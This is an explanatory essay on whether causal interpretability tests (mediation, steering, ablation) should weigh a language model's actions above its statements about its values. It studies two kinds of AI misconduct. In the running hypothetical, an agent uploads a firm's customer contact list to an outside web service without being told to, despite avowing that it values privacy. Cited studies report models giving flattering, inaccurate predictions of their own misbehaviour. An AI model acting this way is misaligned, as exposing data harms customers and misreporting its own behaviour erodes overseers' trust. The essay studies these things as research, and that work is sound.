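# Does a causal test of a language model's values favour what it does over what it says?

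## What is the causal criterion, and why do a model's statements raise a problem for it?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. Companies now run many of them as agents that edit files, send messages or operate other software. People who build or rely on such a model often want to know what it values, meaning which considerations make a lasting difference to what it does. They can ask it or watch it work. A researcher with access to the network can also test its values causally, by recording and altering its internal activity while it computes. This test raises a difficulty because the model's statements about its values also have causes inside the network.

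Suppose a user asks a model how it treats personal data, and the model answers that it ranks users' privacy above convenience. Later the same model works as an agent for a small firm, removing duplicates from a list of customers' contact details. It could do this on the firm's own computer, but it uploads the list to an outside web service and finishes sooner. Nobody had told it to upload the list or forbidden it to do so.

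The answer to the user is an *avowal*, which is a statement a model makes in its own voice about what it values or how much. The upload is an *enacted choice*, which is an output that selects or carries out one course of action over another. The two seem to conflict, and most people's first reaction is probably to treat the upload as better evidence of what the model values.

### How one network produces both

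*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) briefly describes how a language model produces text. A prompt enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

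The numbers computed along the way are the activations, and a pattern among them is an *internal state*. The model uses the same weights, layers and procedure for picking tokens whether it states something or uploads a file. When it states something, the tokens form a sentence for a person to read. When it uploads a file, they form a command in a fixed format (a tool call), which the surrounding software executes.

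The model's statement and its upload may have different causes. The two prompts differ, so the activations differ, and the pattern that produces the statement may have little to do with the pattern that produces the upload command.

### The criterion and its origins

The *causal criterion* is the proposal that a model holds a value if an internal state representing that value helps produce its choices. A value that meets this criterion is an *operative value*. No single publication seems to state the criterion in this form. It combines a method from statistics with an idea about what values are.

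The method is causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*, from the part that does not. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug works partly directly and partly through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. They were dissatisfied with the two usual ways of studying a network, because a classifier trained on activations can show that information is present but not that it affects the output, and a behavioural test normally leaves the internal cause unknown.

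The idea about values comes from shard theory, an account of human psychology. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Pope and Turner, 2022) treats values as influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting. On this view, to value friendship is to have something that influences one's decisions in the situations that activate it, whatever one would say about friendship if asked. The word "choices" in the causal criterion also comes from shard theory, since mediation analysis refers only to an outcome.

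In philosophy, *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) gives a similar idea as a "straightforward answer" to the question of where values are located in thought. On this answer, people decide using explicit representations of value, and these representations are their values.

Passing such a test is easiest to picture in a very simple system. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that moves through mazes, often towards a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels whose activity tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced that activity with activity recorded in another maze, with the cheese in a different place, the network's route changed. This is decent evidence that a goal-like state was helping to produce the moves. But the network outputs only moves and never describes its goals, so a conflict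 like the one over the contact list cannot arise.

It is harder to say when a state of a language model represents a value. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition might be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Likewise, a pattern that appears whenever a text mentions personal data might only indicate the topic. To count as representing the value, it would have to lead the model to favour options that protect the data.

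The most similar published criterion concerns belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use is the causal requirement, that the model tends to draw on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, in determining its output. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for values, since there is no answer key for the values a model ought to turn out to have. A test for values therefore has to rely more on the causal requirement.

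Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. Because values are supposed to last, an operative value is best understood as a standing tendency of the weights to produce the relevant state in the relevant situations. A single run gives only a little evidence of such a tendency.

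### The indirect effect

The *indirect effect* is the part of an input's effect on an output that passes through a given mediator. To measure it, one needs two inputs, $x$ and a contrasting input $x'$. Write $M(x)$ for the value the mediator takes when the network runs on $x$, and $Y$ for the outcome. The indirect effect is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(x, M(x'))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x, M(x))].$$

The second term is the ordinary run on $x$. In the first, the prompt is still $x$, but the experimenter sets the mediator to the value it would have taken on $x'$. Nothing else upstream changes, so any difference in the outcome must have come through the mediator. The expectation averages over a set of such cases.

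In one example, Vig and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that". It gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to its value under "man", and measured the proportional change in the ratio. On a related set of sentences, changing only 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

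The same method applies to the contact list. Let $x$ be the task as the agent received it, with real customers' details, and let $x'$ be the same task with made-up sample contacts. Let $M$ be a state that supposedly represents the value of privacy, and let $Y$ be the probability of the upload. Suppose $Y$ is 0.6 in the ordinary run and rises to 0.9 when the experimenter replaces $M$ with the state from the sample-contact run. The indirect effect is 0.3, which means the original state had been making the upload less likely, though not by enough to prevent it.

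With those invented numbers, privacy would be an operative value of a model that uploaded the list anyway. Under the causal criterion, then, the upload alone does not show that the model places no value on privacy. If the probability had instead stayed at 0.6, the state representing privacy would have made no measurable difference to this choice, and researchers would have to test other states and other choices. But the avowal was that privacy ranks *above* convenience, which is a stronger claim. Testing it would also require measuring the effect of whatever state represents convenience, over many choices in which the two values compete.

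*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that an indirect effect can depend on which of the two prompts supplies the background. Putting the sample-contact state into the real-contact run and doing the reverse need not have equal and opposite effects, because a component's influence depends on what the rest of the network is doing. (Pearl's definition fixes the input at its baseline value; some later writers fix it at the other value but still call the result an indirect effect.) When the two prompts differed by a single word, as in a test of singular and plural subjects, both procedures ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On another task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.15. A good privacy experiment would therefore change as little as possible between $x$ and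 $x'$.

### Steering, ablation and the ordinary run

Much of the evidence about internal states comes from two simpler interventions. One is *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see how its outputs change. Researchers often get the direction by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as cautious and reckless ones, and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. If $h$ is an activation vector and $v$ is the direction, steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where the dose $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ is added.

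In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added the same directions while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they played games involving risk. Many directions changed the models' answers or their choices in the games, but not both. The researchers compared each effect with that of random directions, which was necessary because almost any direction will change something if added strongly enough.

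*Ablation* is removing a direction or component from a model's activations to see which outputs depend on it. For a direction $q$ of length one, this means replacing an activation vector $h$ with $h - (h \cdot q)\,q$, which leaves no activity along $q$. Researchers may also set a component to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) lists both options among the usual counterfactual interventions.

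Steering shows that a state can change an output. For the state to mediate the input's effect in ordinary operation, the input must also change the state. Steering doesn't test this link, because the experimenter supplies the state. Suppose that adding a "privacy direction" reliably stops the agent from uploading contact lists, but that activity along this direction is the same whether the list holds real customers or made-up ones. Then $M(x') = M(x)$, so the two terms of the formula are equal and the indirect effect is zero, however large the effect of steering. In the drug example, Pearl draws a related distinction between prescribing a dose of aspirin and considering the amount the patient would actually have taken.

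The second link can also mislead, because an intervention may put the network into a state that no real prompt produces and activate mechanisms that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues (2025) call such a mechanism a "hidden pathway" in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour did not change. They then ran a standard search for a direction that switches the model's answer when swapped between two runs. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of the search's successes got most of their margin from the planted pathways, when these were of the kinds that produce visibly abnormal activity in individual units. The intervention gave the expected answer,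 and a researcher who did not know about the planted pathways would have credited the wrong mechanism.

It is uncertain how often this happens without planting. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted kind of search on one grammatical task. Their check often misses pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range, so the true shares could be higher. Measuring an indirect effect still carries this risk because it also combines one prompt with a state from another. But the inserted state is at least one that the network reaches by itself.

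Ablation comes closer to the ordinary run because it removes activity that was already there. If removing the privacy direction makes the upload more likely, and the removal did not simply disrupt the network, then the choice depended on that direction to some degree. A null result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a network can compensate for what was removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that GPT-2 contains backup heads that take over when others stop working, so removing a component that matters in the ordinary run can leave the output almost unchanged.

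### The avowal has causes too

There is a respectable basis for the instinct to believe the upload over what the model said about its values. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the most convincing evidence of an intent to deceive is catching someone in actions that contradict what they assert. The causal criterion can seem to turn this instinct into a principle. If values are what drive choices, the upload seems to be better evidence of the model's values because it is a choice and not just talk.

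But the model's sentence about privacy also has internal causes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) models the values a system expresses as the joint result of its weights, the prompt and the reasoning it writes out before answering. The sentence passed through the same layers as the upload command, and a researcher could use the same tools to steer or ablate the internal states that helped to produce it, or to measure their indirect effects. Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a test for "use" already does something like this for belief. It alters a supposed representation of truth and checks how likely the model is to answer "True" or "False", so it tests a statement. It is therefore unclear whether the causal criterion ranks the upload above the sentence about privacy.

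## Does anything in the definition of mediation separate actions from statements?

The causal criterion requires that an internal state represent the value, that the state have effects, and that those effects include the model's choices. If the criterion gives more weight to the upload of the contact list than to the model's sentence about privacy, one of these three requirements must be the reason.

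### Effects and representation

The requirement that the state have effects doesn't favour actions over statements. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal research on neural networks, defines the indirect effect for "some output metric". Its definition also covers ablation, because the researcher can set the mediator to an average over many prompts or to zero.

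The metric can be anything a researcher can compute from the model's outputs, such as the probability of an upload command or the share of answers in which the model claims to value privacy. Vig and colleagues measured a verbal outcome, the probability of "he" relative to "she". Mueller and colleagues open their survey with a model that refuses a user's request, and ask whether a concept of toxicity mediated the refusal. A refusal is both a statement and a decision not to help, and the formula gives the same number however researchers classify it.

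The requirement of representation also looks neutral between actions and statements. Chalmers describes a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its effects. In his example, a researcher amplifies a unit's activity. If the system then either talks about cats or seeks them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. A state that represents a value must also favour some options over others, but a model can do this in words, for example by reading two data policies and saying which is better.

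The word "choices" is the only remaining part of the definition that could separate actions from statements. To decide what the word should cover, it helps to know how much an assertion has in common with other things an agent does.

### Asserting something is an act done for reasons

Donald Davidson gave the standard account of acting for a reason in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 article that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that their action is of that kind. For example, a person might exercise because they want to lose weight and think exercise will do it. Davidson calls the attitude and belief together the primary reason. Pro attitudes include passing urges, lifelong traits, goals and values.

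Davidson's main claim is that the primary reason for an action causes it. His argument depends on what it means to act because of a reason. Someone may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet exercise only because a friend asked them to. They had a reason to exercise, but it was not why they did it. Davidson thinks that causation is the only good candidate for the missing connection between the reason and the action. The causal criterion relies on much the same idea, since it separates a value that a model merely represents from one that helps to produce what the model does.

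Several of Davidson's examples are things people say. A man who boasts from vanity wants others to admire him and believes that boasting will make them do so. Learning someone's reason for a remark may reveal that they meant it as a lie. Davidson counts anything an agent does intentionally as an action, and people usually assert things intentionally. So a person who says "I value honesty" says it for some reason, perhaps because they want to tell the truth about themselves and believe it is true.

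This carries over to a language model only if the model has states that work like attitudes and beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that many AI systems have beliefs and desires, if beliefs are representations of how things are and desires are representations of a target or rankings of possible outcomes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good evidence that language models represent the world, but doubt that the models' behaviour is stable enough from one prompt to the next to reveal lasting goals. What makes a text output an action is a further question. All that matters here is that the same doubts apply to the upload, since a model too unstable to assert something for a reason is also too unstable to upload a file for a reason.

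Some philosophers reject Davidson's account. *Reasons for Action* (2011) attributes confusion about the agent's own reasons to it and offers a different account of how those reasons explain an action. But denying that values work as causes is an objection to the causal criterion as a whole, and gives no reason to apply it to actions alone.

The argument for equal treatment is then short:

1. A state mediates an output if changing the state, with the prompt held fixed, changes the output.
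2. This definition places no restriction on the output.
3. Avowals and enacted choices are both outputs, and if a model does anything for reasons, it can do either of them for reasons.
4. So a state may mediate the avowal, the enacted choice, both or neither, and a finding about one of them has no built-in authority over a finding about the other.

### The privacy case in numbers

Suppose researchers ask the model from the earlier example many times whether it values privacy, and give it many versions of the contact-list task. They find two internal states, V and S, and ablate each in turn. The numbers below are invented.

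| Condition | Avows that it values privacy | Protects the data in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 95% | 40% |
| State V ablated | 93% | 10% |
| State S ablated | 40% | 39% |

Removing V lowers the rate of protection by 30 percentage points and the rate of avowal by 2. Removing S lowers avowal by 55 points and protection by 1. If the task normally activates V and the question normally activates S, then V mediates the action and S mediates the avowal.

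We can use the definition only to fill in the table's cells, and no step in the calculation uses the column headings. Someone who swapped the headings would do the same arithmetic and conclude that V mediates the avowal. The claim that the right-hand column shows the model's real values needs another premise.

The table also counts against the view that the causal criterion favours actions. If V represents the value of privacy, then privacy is an operative value here, as it was in the earlier example, and the plain avowal "I value privacy" is true by that criterion. Yet the model fails to protect the data 60% of the time in the ordinary run, so an observer who trusted actions over words would probably call its avowals empty.

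Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran an experiment roughly like this. They trained language models to choose products on behalf of fictitious characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state the weights.

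The researchers saved two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model at different points in training. The weights implied by the earlier version's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (about 0.25). For the later version, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. They then built 32 pairs of models, training both members of each pair on the same new character, one on top of the earlier version and one on top of the later. They estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices, then repeated the procedure with the stated weights as the output.

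In the models with inaccurate statements, the components that mattered most for choosing were around layer 49, while those that mattered most for stating were around layer 38. In the models with accurate statements, importance for both peaked at layer 38. The similarity between the patterns for choosing and stating averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means an exact match. The inaccurate models are therefore fairly close to the invented table, since what they choose and what they state have largely separate causes.

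Atkinson and colleagues do treat the choices as the standard and grade the statements against them. They have good reason to, because they asked the models how they would weigh the attributes when choosing, so the statements were about the choices. The causal method did not set that standard and works the same way on both tasks. Unlike in the privacy case, the models spoke about a character's preferences, so their statements were not quite avowals.

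### What a sentence is about and what produced it

A model's statement that it values something may be caused by a state that represents something else. For example, if training rewarded answers that users liked, a state that represents the user's approval may produce the sentence "I value honesty." S in the table could be such a state. It would then be the main reason the model says it values privacy, and the model would keep saying so if V disappeared.

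Atkinson and colleagues call a self-report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. The avowal in the invented case is faithful by the causal criterion but poorly grounded. A model with S but no V would produce the same sentence about as often, but the sentence would be false.

Some evidence suggests that models' descriptions of themselves often have sources other than the facts they describe. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 models misbehaved across nine sets of tests, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The predictions barely correlated with behaviour (0.04 on average). When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general", given the same information, predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28). The models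 also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their self-predictions look like a general picture of AI assistants with a flattering adjustment. However, the study didn't trace the internal causes of the answers, and predicting a rate of misbehaviour is not the same as stating a value.

Actions share this weakness with speech. A rich man may give to a hospital from vanity, and the gift looks like generosity. In one of Davidson's examples, James goes to church to please his mother, which leaves open whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty. In another, someone who poisons Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning.

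Models' actions have the same problem. Mueller and colleagues discuss a refusal whose mediator might be a concept of toxicity or merely the mention of a demographic group. A user who saw the refusal could attribute it to a concern for decency that played no part in it. Similarly, an agent may keep the contact list on the firm's computer because of V, or because some other state responds to the task's resemblance to a test.

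Inferring a value from an action is in one way harder than inferring it from an avowal, because the avowal names the value and the upload does not. On Davidson's account, an action comes from an attitude together with a belief, so many different pairs could explain the upload. The agent may have given privacy little weight, or it may have given privacy a great deal of weight and falsely believed that the web service belonged to the firm. Only the first explanation conflicts with the avowal. Many pairs could also explain the avowal, including a desire for approval and a belief about what wins it. An observer who sees only the output has to interpret it in both cases, and internal tests help in both for the same reason.

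### Narrow and wide readings of "choice"

On a wide reading of "choice", a model makes a choice when it says one thing but could have said another. If S represents approval, then on this reading approval is also an operative value of the model, because it affects what the model tells people. The researchers would conclude that privacy somewhat influences how the model handles files and that approval strongly influences how it talks about privacy.

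A narrow reading counts only non-verbal acts as choices, such as uploading a file, deleting a record or spending money. On this reading, V passes the test and S does not, so actions take priority over statements, as they did in the first reaction to the upload. But this priority comes from defining "choice" to exclude statements, so the result cannot settle whether actions deserve more authority than statements.

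Definitions of other mental states in terms of action can seem to support the narrow reading. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, defines belief for agents in formal games, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. This definition refers only to behaviour. An analogous definition of valuing privacy would depend on whether an agent acts as though privacy mattered, and one might expect it to exclude what the agent says.

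That expectation is wrong because the games count messages as acts. In one of the games Sahbane and colleagues built, a sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to a receiver, who bets on what the sender saw. The report is the sender's only decision. The sender usually does best if the receiver bets correctly, but in about a tenth of cases it gains more by misleading the receiver. Any preferences we ascribe to the sender are therefore based on what it reports, so "acting as if" favours acts over statements only if we also assume that statements are not acts.

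Another of the games shows what can go wrong when testing only one type of output. A signaller, who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this move and attacks if the signaller retreats. The signaller's best policy is to defend whether it is strong or weak. A signaller that has observed that it is weak therefore defends, exactly as it would have if it were strong, and so fails the second condition for belief. Sahbane and colleagues accept that it therefore does not believe it is weak. This may be a convenient way of speaking when detecting deception in a game, but it seems wrong as a general account of belief, because the signaller has the information and just has no use for it in this decision.

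The narrow reading of "choice" would exclude values in the same way, most clearly honesty. An agent shows honesty mostly in what it asserts and declines to assert. If assertions can't be choices, a state that reliably stops a model from lying to users would not count as producing a choice, and honesty could hardly ever be an operative value. The same goes for tact, and for much of what people want from a model that mainly talks.

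A practical defence of the narrow reading would depend on the firm's interests. The firm cares whether its customers' details are sent outside the company, and a sentence about privacy doesn't send them, so it makes sense for the firm to measure uploads. But when a patient asks a model about a drug, the model's answer is the output that can do harm.

### Does a choice weigh options in a way that an avowal does not?

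A better argument for trusting choices is that they involve trade-offs. The agent with the contact list could work slowly and keep the data private, or finish sooner and expose it. Saying "I value privacy" requires no trade-off, and a model may say it only because its training data contained many similar sentences. If holding a value means giving something weight against other things, then a choice can reveal those weights in a way that a learned sentence can't.

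This adds a condition to the criterion, since mediation does not require any weighing. On Davidson's account, acting for a reason does not require it either. One attitude and one belief are enough, and Davidson distinguishes this from practical reasoning, "which involves the weighing of competing reasons". The condition is still attractive because it would exclude a state that triggers a stock phrase, and it fits the avowal in the original example, which ranked privacy above convenience.

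Researchers can also test the condition causally. Suppose, to extend the invented case, that a third state C represents convenience. Ablating V lowers the rate of protection from 40% to 10%, and ablating C raises it to 70%, while the rate of avowal stays close to 95% both times. The model's handling of the file would then depend on both considerations, which have opposite effects, but its avowal would depend on neither. This difference between action and statement would be real, but the researchers would have found it by measurement, and they might find the reverse in another model or with another question.

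Some enacted choices probably do involve weighing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), two models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete. The researchers computed a utility score for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe (a simple predictor that reads activations) to predict the scores. The probe's direction predicted preferences among new tasks, and steering along it changed what the models chose. If a model compares options on a common scale, we would expect it to have an internal score for each option, though such a score is not itself the comparison.

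Other choices involve no trade-off. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies prompts such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30". Every number is an equally good answer, yet models favour some over others. The paper mentions similar habits in how agents pick among tools that do the same job. An agent that always picks the same one of two equivalent file converters shows a consistent preference in its actions, but it gives up nothing and reveals no value.

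When a model reasons in writing before it acts, that reasoning may not have determined the action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two models that reason in writing and then either call a tool or don't. A linear probe could usually predict which they would do from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. It scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and which way they steered. Steering along an unrelated direction in the activations reversed none.

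In their example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. This reasoning looks like deliberation, but the researchers' steering had pushed the model towards calling a tool.

The early decisions in these results may still have been weighed, because a model can weigh options while it processes the prompt, before it writes anything. A probe can also pick up the words a model is about to write instead of a settled decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on activations taken just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time, but identified the model's final answer only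 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. This is less of a concern for the tool calls, which come long after the point where Esakkiraja and colleagues read the activations, and the steering results don't depend on the probe.

Models also differ in when a probe can read their decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways of deciding whether to intervene or abstain. In a model that answers directly, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly before any explanation, but in one trained to reason first, the decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning. Some models seem to settle some actions by deliberating in writing and others before they start.

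Avowals are mixed as well, and many of them are probably learned sentences. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure, the models tended to say never, or nearly never, whatever the subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, although its real rate varied. We would expect a model that is reciting a learned sentence to give the same answer even where its behaviour differs.

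But a model can also state things about its preferences that it could not have copied from a text. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) used the method that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted, with random weights that the training examples never stated. According to the review *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the weights that the trained models stated correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Models without the training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just repeating a stock phrase. This doesn't prove that their reports came from the process that makes the choices. As the review points out, training may have stored a separate fact about the preferences, which the reports then drew on. Reporting the weights accurately is also different from using them to make a choice.

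Avowals that do weigh something are to be found in cases where the model has competing reasons about what to say. Suppose a firm instructs the model to encourage customers to share their details, and a customer asks whether it cares about privacy. Candour is a reason for one answer, and the firm's interests are a reason for another. Researchers could look for a state representing each consideration and ablate each in turn, as with V and C. None of the experiments described here has done this, so we don't know how often avowals would pass. But nothing about speech prevents an avowal from passing, and an action can fail, as the habitual use of one file converter would.

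Actions and statements can therefore each involve either weighing or reciting. Actions may well involve weighing more often than statements do. If so, an action would usually be better evidence of how a model trades one consideration against another. That would be an empirical rule with exceptions, and an observer would need to check whether a particular upload was one of them.

Even when an agent weighs its options, its choice shows only which consideration prevailed. In the second essay of the same collection, on weakness of will, Davidson discusses people who intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better. He argues that this is possible even if reasons are causes, because the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. A person who eats the cake may sincerely judge that they should not. If a language model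 can make judgements of this kind, then an upload made after real weighing would show that convenience had more causal force on that occasion, but not whether the model ranked it higher. Whether a model's values are the considerations with the most causal force or the ones it ranks highest depends on what valuing is.

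## What counts as an action when every output is text?

The narrow reading of "choice" depends on being able to tell which of a model's outputs are actions. Researchers who compare models' words with their actions also have to decide this, and they have done so in very different ways. In some experiments the "action" is a tool call, and in others it is the letter A or B.

### Ordering outputs by their consequences

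The table uses the privacy example to sort the outputs that researchers call actions by how large their consequences are.

| Output | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking values in the abstract | The model answers that privacy matters more than convenience | Nothing, unless someone relies on the answer |
| Choosing in a described dilemma | The model reads a story about an assistant with a contact list and picks "A: keep the file on the computer" | Nothing, since the list doesn't exist |
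| Choosing which task to do | The model picks cleaning up a list over writing an advert, and then does it | One piece of work exists and the other doesn't |
| A tool call that changes something | The model issues the upload command | The customers' details leave the firm |

Researchers usually study task choice by offering a model many pairs of tasks. The LessWrong post *do llms have stable preferences* turns such choices into a rating for each task, with opting out fixed at zero. A negative rating means the model would usually rather skip the task. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the term "consequential actions" for tool calls that change an application's state or have effects outside it.

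The consequences of an output depend partly on the model's surroundings. If an engineer replaced the outside web service with a convincing imitation, the upload command would send the list to nobody. But the model would receive the same prompt, so it would compute the same activations and produce the same command. A consequence can influence an output only through information available to the model beforehand. A fake tool can therefore provide good evidence about a model's values, as long as nothing in the prompt reveals that it is fake. A dilemma that is obviously a quiz provides weaker evidence, because the model may respond to it differently than to a real task.

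### Saying something can be doing something

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often act by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to come" is making a promise, not describing one. Such an utterance can misfire in the wrong circumstances, such as when a passer-by with no authority tries to name a new ship. Austin first contrasted these utterances with statements of fact, but he came to think that stating something is also an act and can go wrong in similar ways.

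Models can act by speaking too. If a firm lets its customer-service model approve refunds, the model approves one by writing "Your refund is approved." A tool call works in much the same way, and it fails if the model misspells the tool's name.

Some tool calls are also speech. In one scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a model commits to a decision through a single tool call, and the action the researchers count is telling a prospective customer a detail of a financial firm's data policy. If only tool calls were actions, this disclosure would be an action when made through the tool but not when typed into a chat.

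Another proposal is to sort outputs by what they are for. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the list is wrong, but if the man's own list doesn't match, he bought the wrong things. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's list is meant to fit the world and the shopper's list is meant to make the world fit it. Statements seem to be like the detective's list, and tool calls like the shopper's.

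Many of a model's outputs are hard to classify as either saying or doing. "Donate to this charity" is a sentence meant to change what the user does, while a database query is a tool call meant to find something out. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models three questions about the same situation: whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and "Do you report?" It treats the answer to the last question as the model's decision, although "yes" could equally be a prediction.

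Avowals are ambiguous in the same way. "I rank privacy above convenience" could be a report about the model or a promise to its user. If it was a report, the upload suggests that it was false, and the model should stop saying it. If it was a promise, the model broke it and should change how it handles files. Direction of fit helps identify what went wrong, but it doesn't settle which of the two outputs shows what the model values. It also depends on an output's purpose, and people can use the same sentence from a model as either a report or a promise. Neither Austin's point nor direction of fit cleanly separates a model's words from its actions.

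### Comparisons in which the action is another answer

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, inferred from what someone says they prefer, from *revealed preferences*, inferred from what they choose. Several studies have tested whether the two differ in language models, but in most of them the model chose by answering another question.

One large set of written actions comes from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025). They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 settings. For each setting, a language model wrote one action expressing and one rejecting each of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then rated how far they agreed with each value in each setting and, in separate queries, chose between its two actions.

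Shen and colleagues' alignment score makes the gap between rating and action look very large. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the models' averages ranged from about 0.18 to 0.56. But it is an F1 score that measures only how well the two tasks agree about the values a model rejects, which are a minority, and random answers would score about 0.3. The rating and the action disagreed in 14 to 19% of cases. That is better than chance, but by less than it might seem, because the models endorsed 70 to 80% of the values, so unrelated answers would have disagreed only about 32 to 42% of the time.

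Some of the mismatches may also come from how the actions were written. In a setting about work in India, a model rejected the value of "social power" but picked an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team and delegates tasks. A manager could do that without valuing social power. When 27 annotators checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% to be correct. The model only chose between two sentences, so none of the actions had a consequence.

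In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general yes-or-no questions and several concrete scenarios for each. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model favours a principle, and compared this with how often its answers in the scenarios followed the same principle. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one item about risk, GPT-4.1's preference reversed completely between the general question and the scenarios.

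These are big shifts, but many of them are not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and chooses whether he likes Veronica or Flora. A model could answer the two differently without inconsistency, because the first is about people in general and the second is about one character. In another pair, the first question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the second is whether a self-driving car should swerve into one person to spare five. Someone can think swerving is acceptable without thinking the car should do it. Again, none of the choices had consequences.

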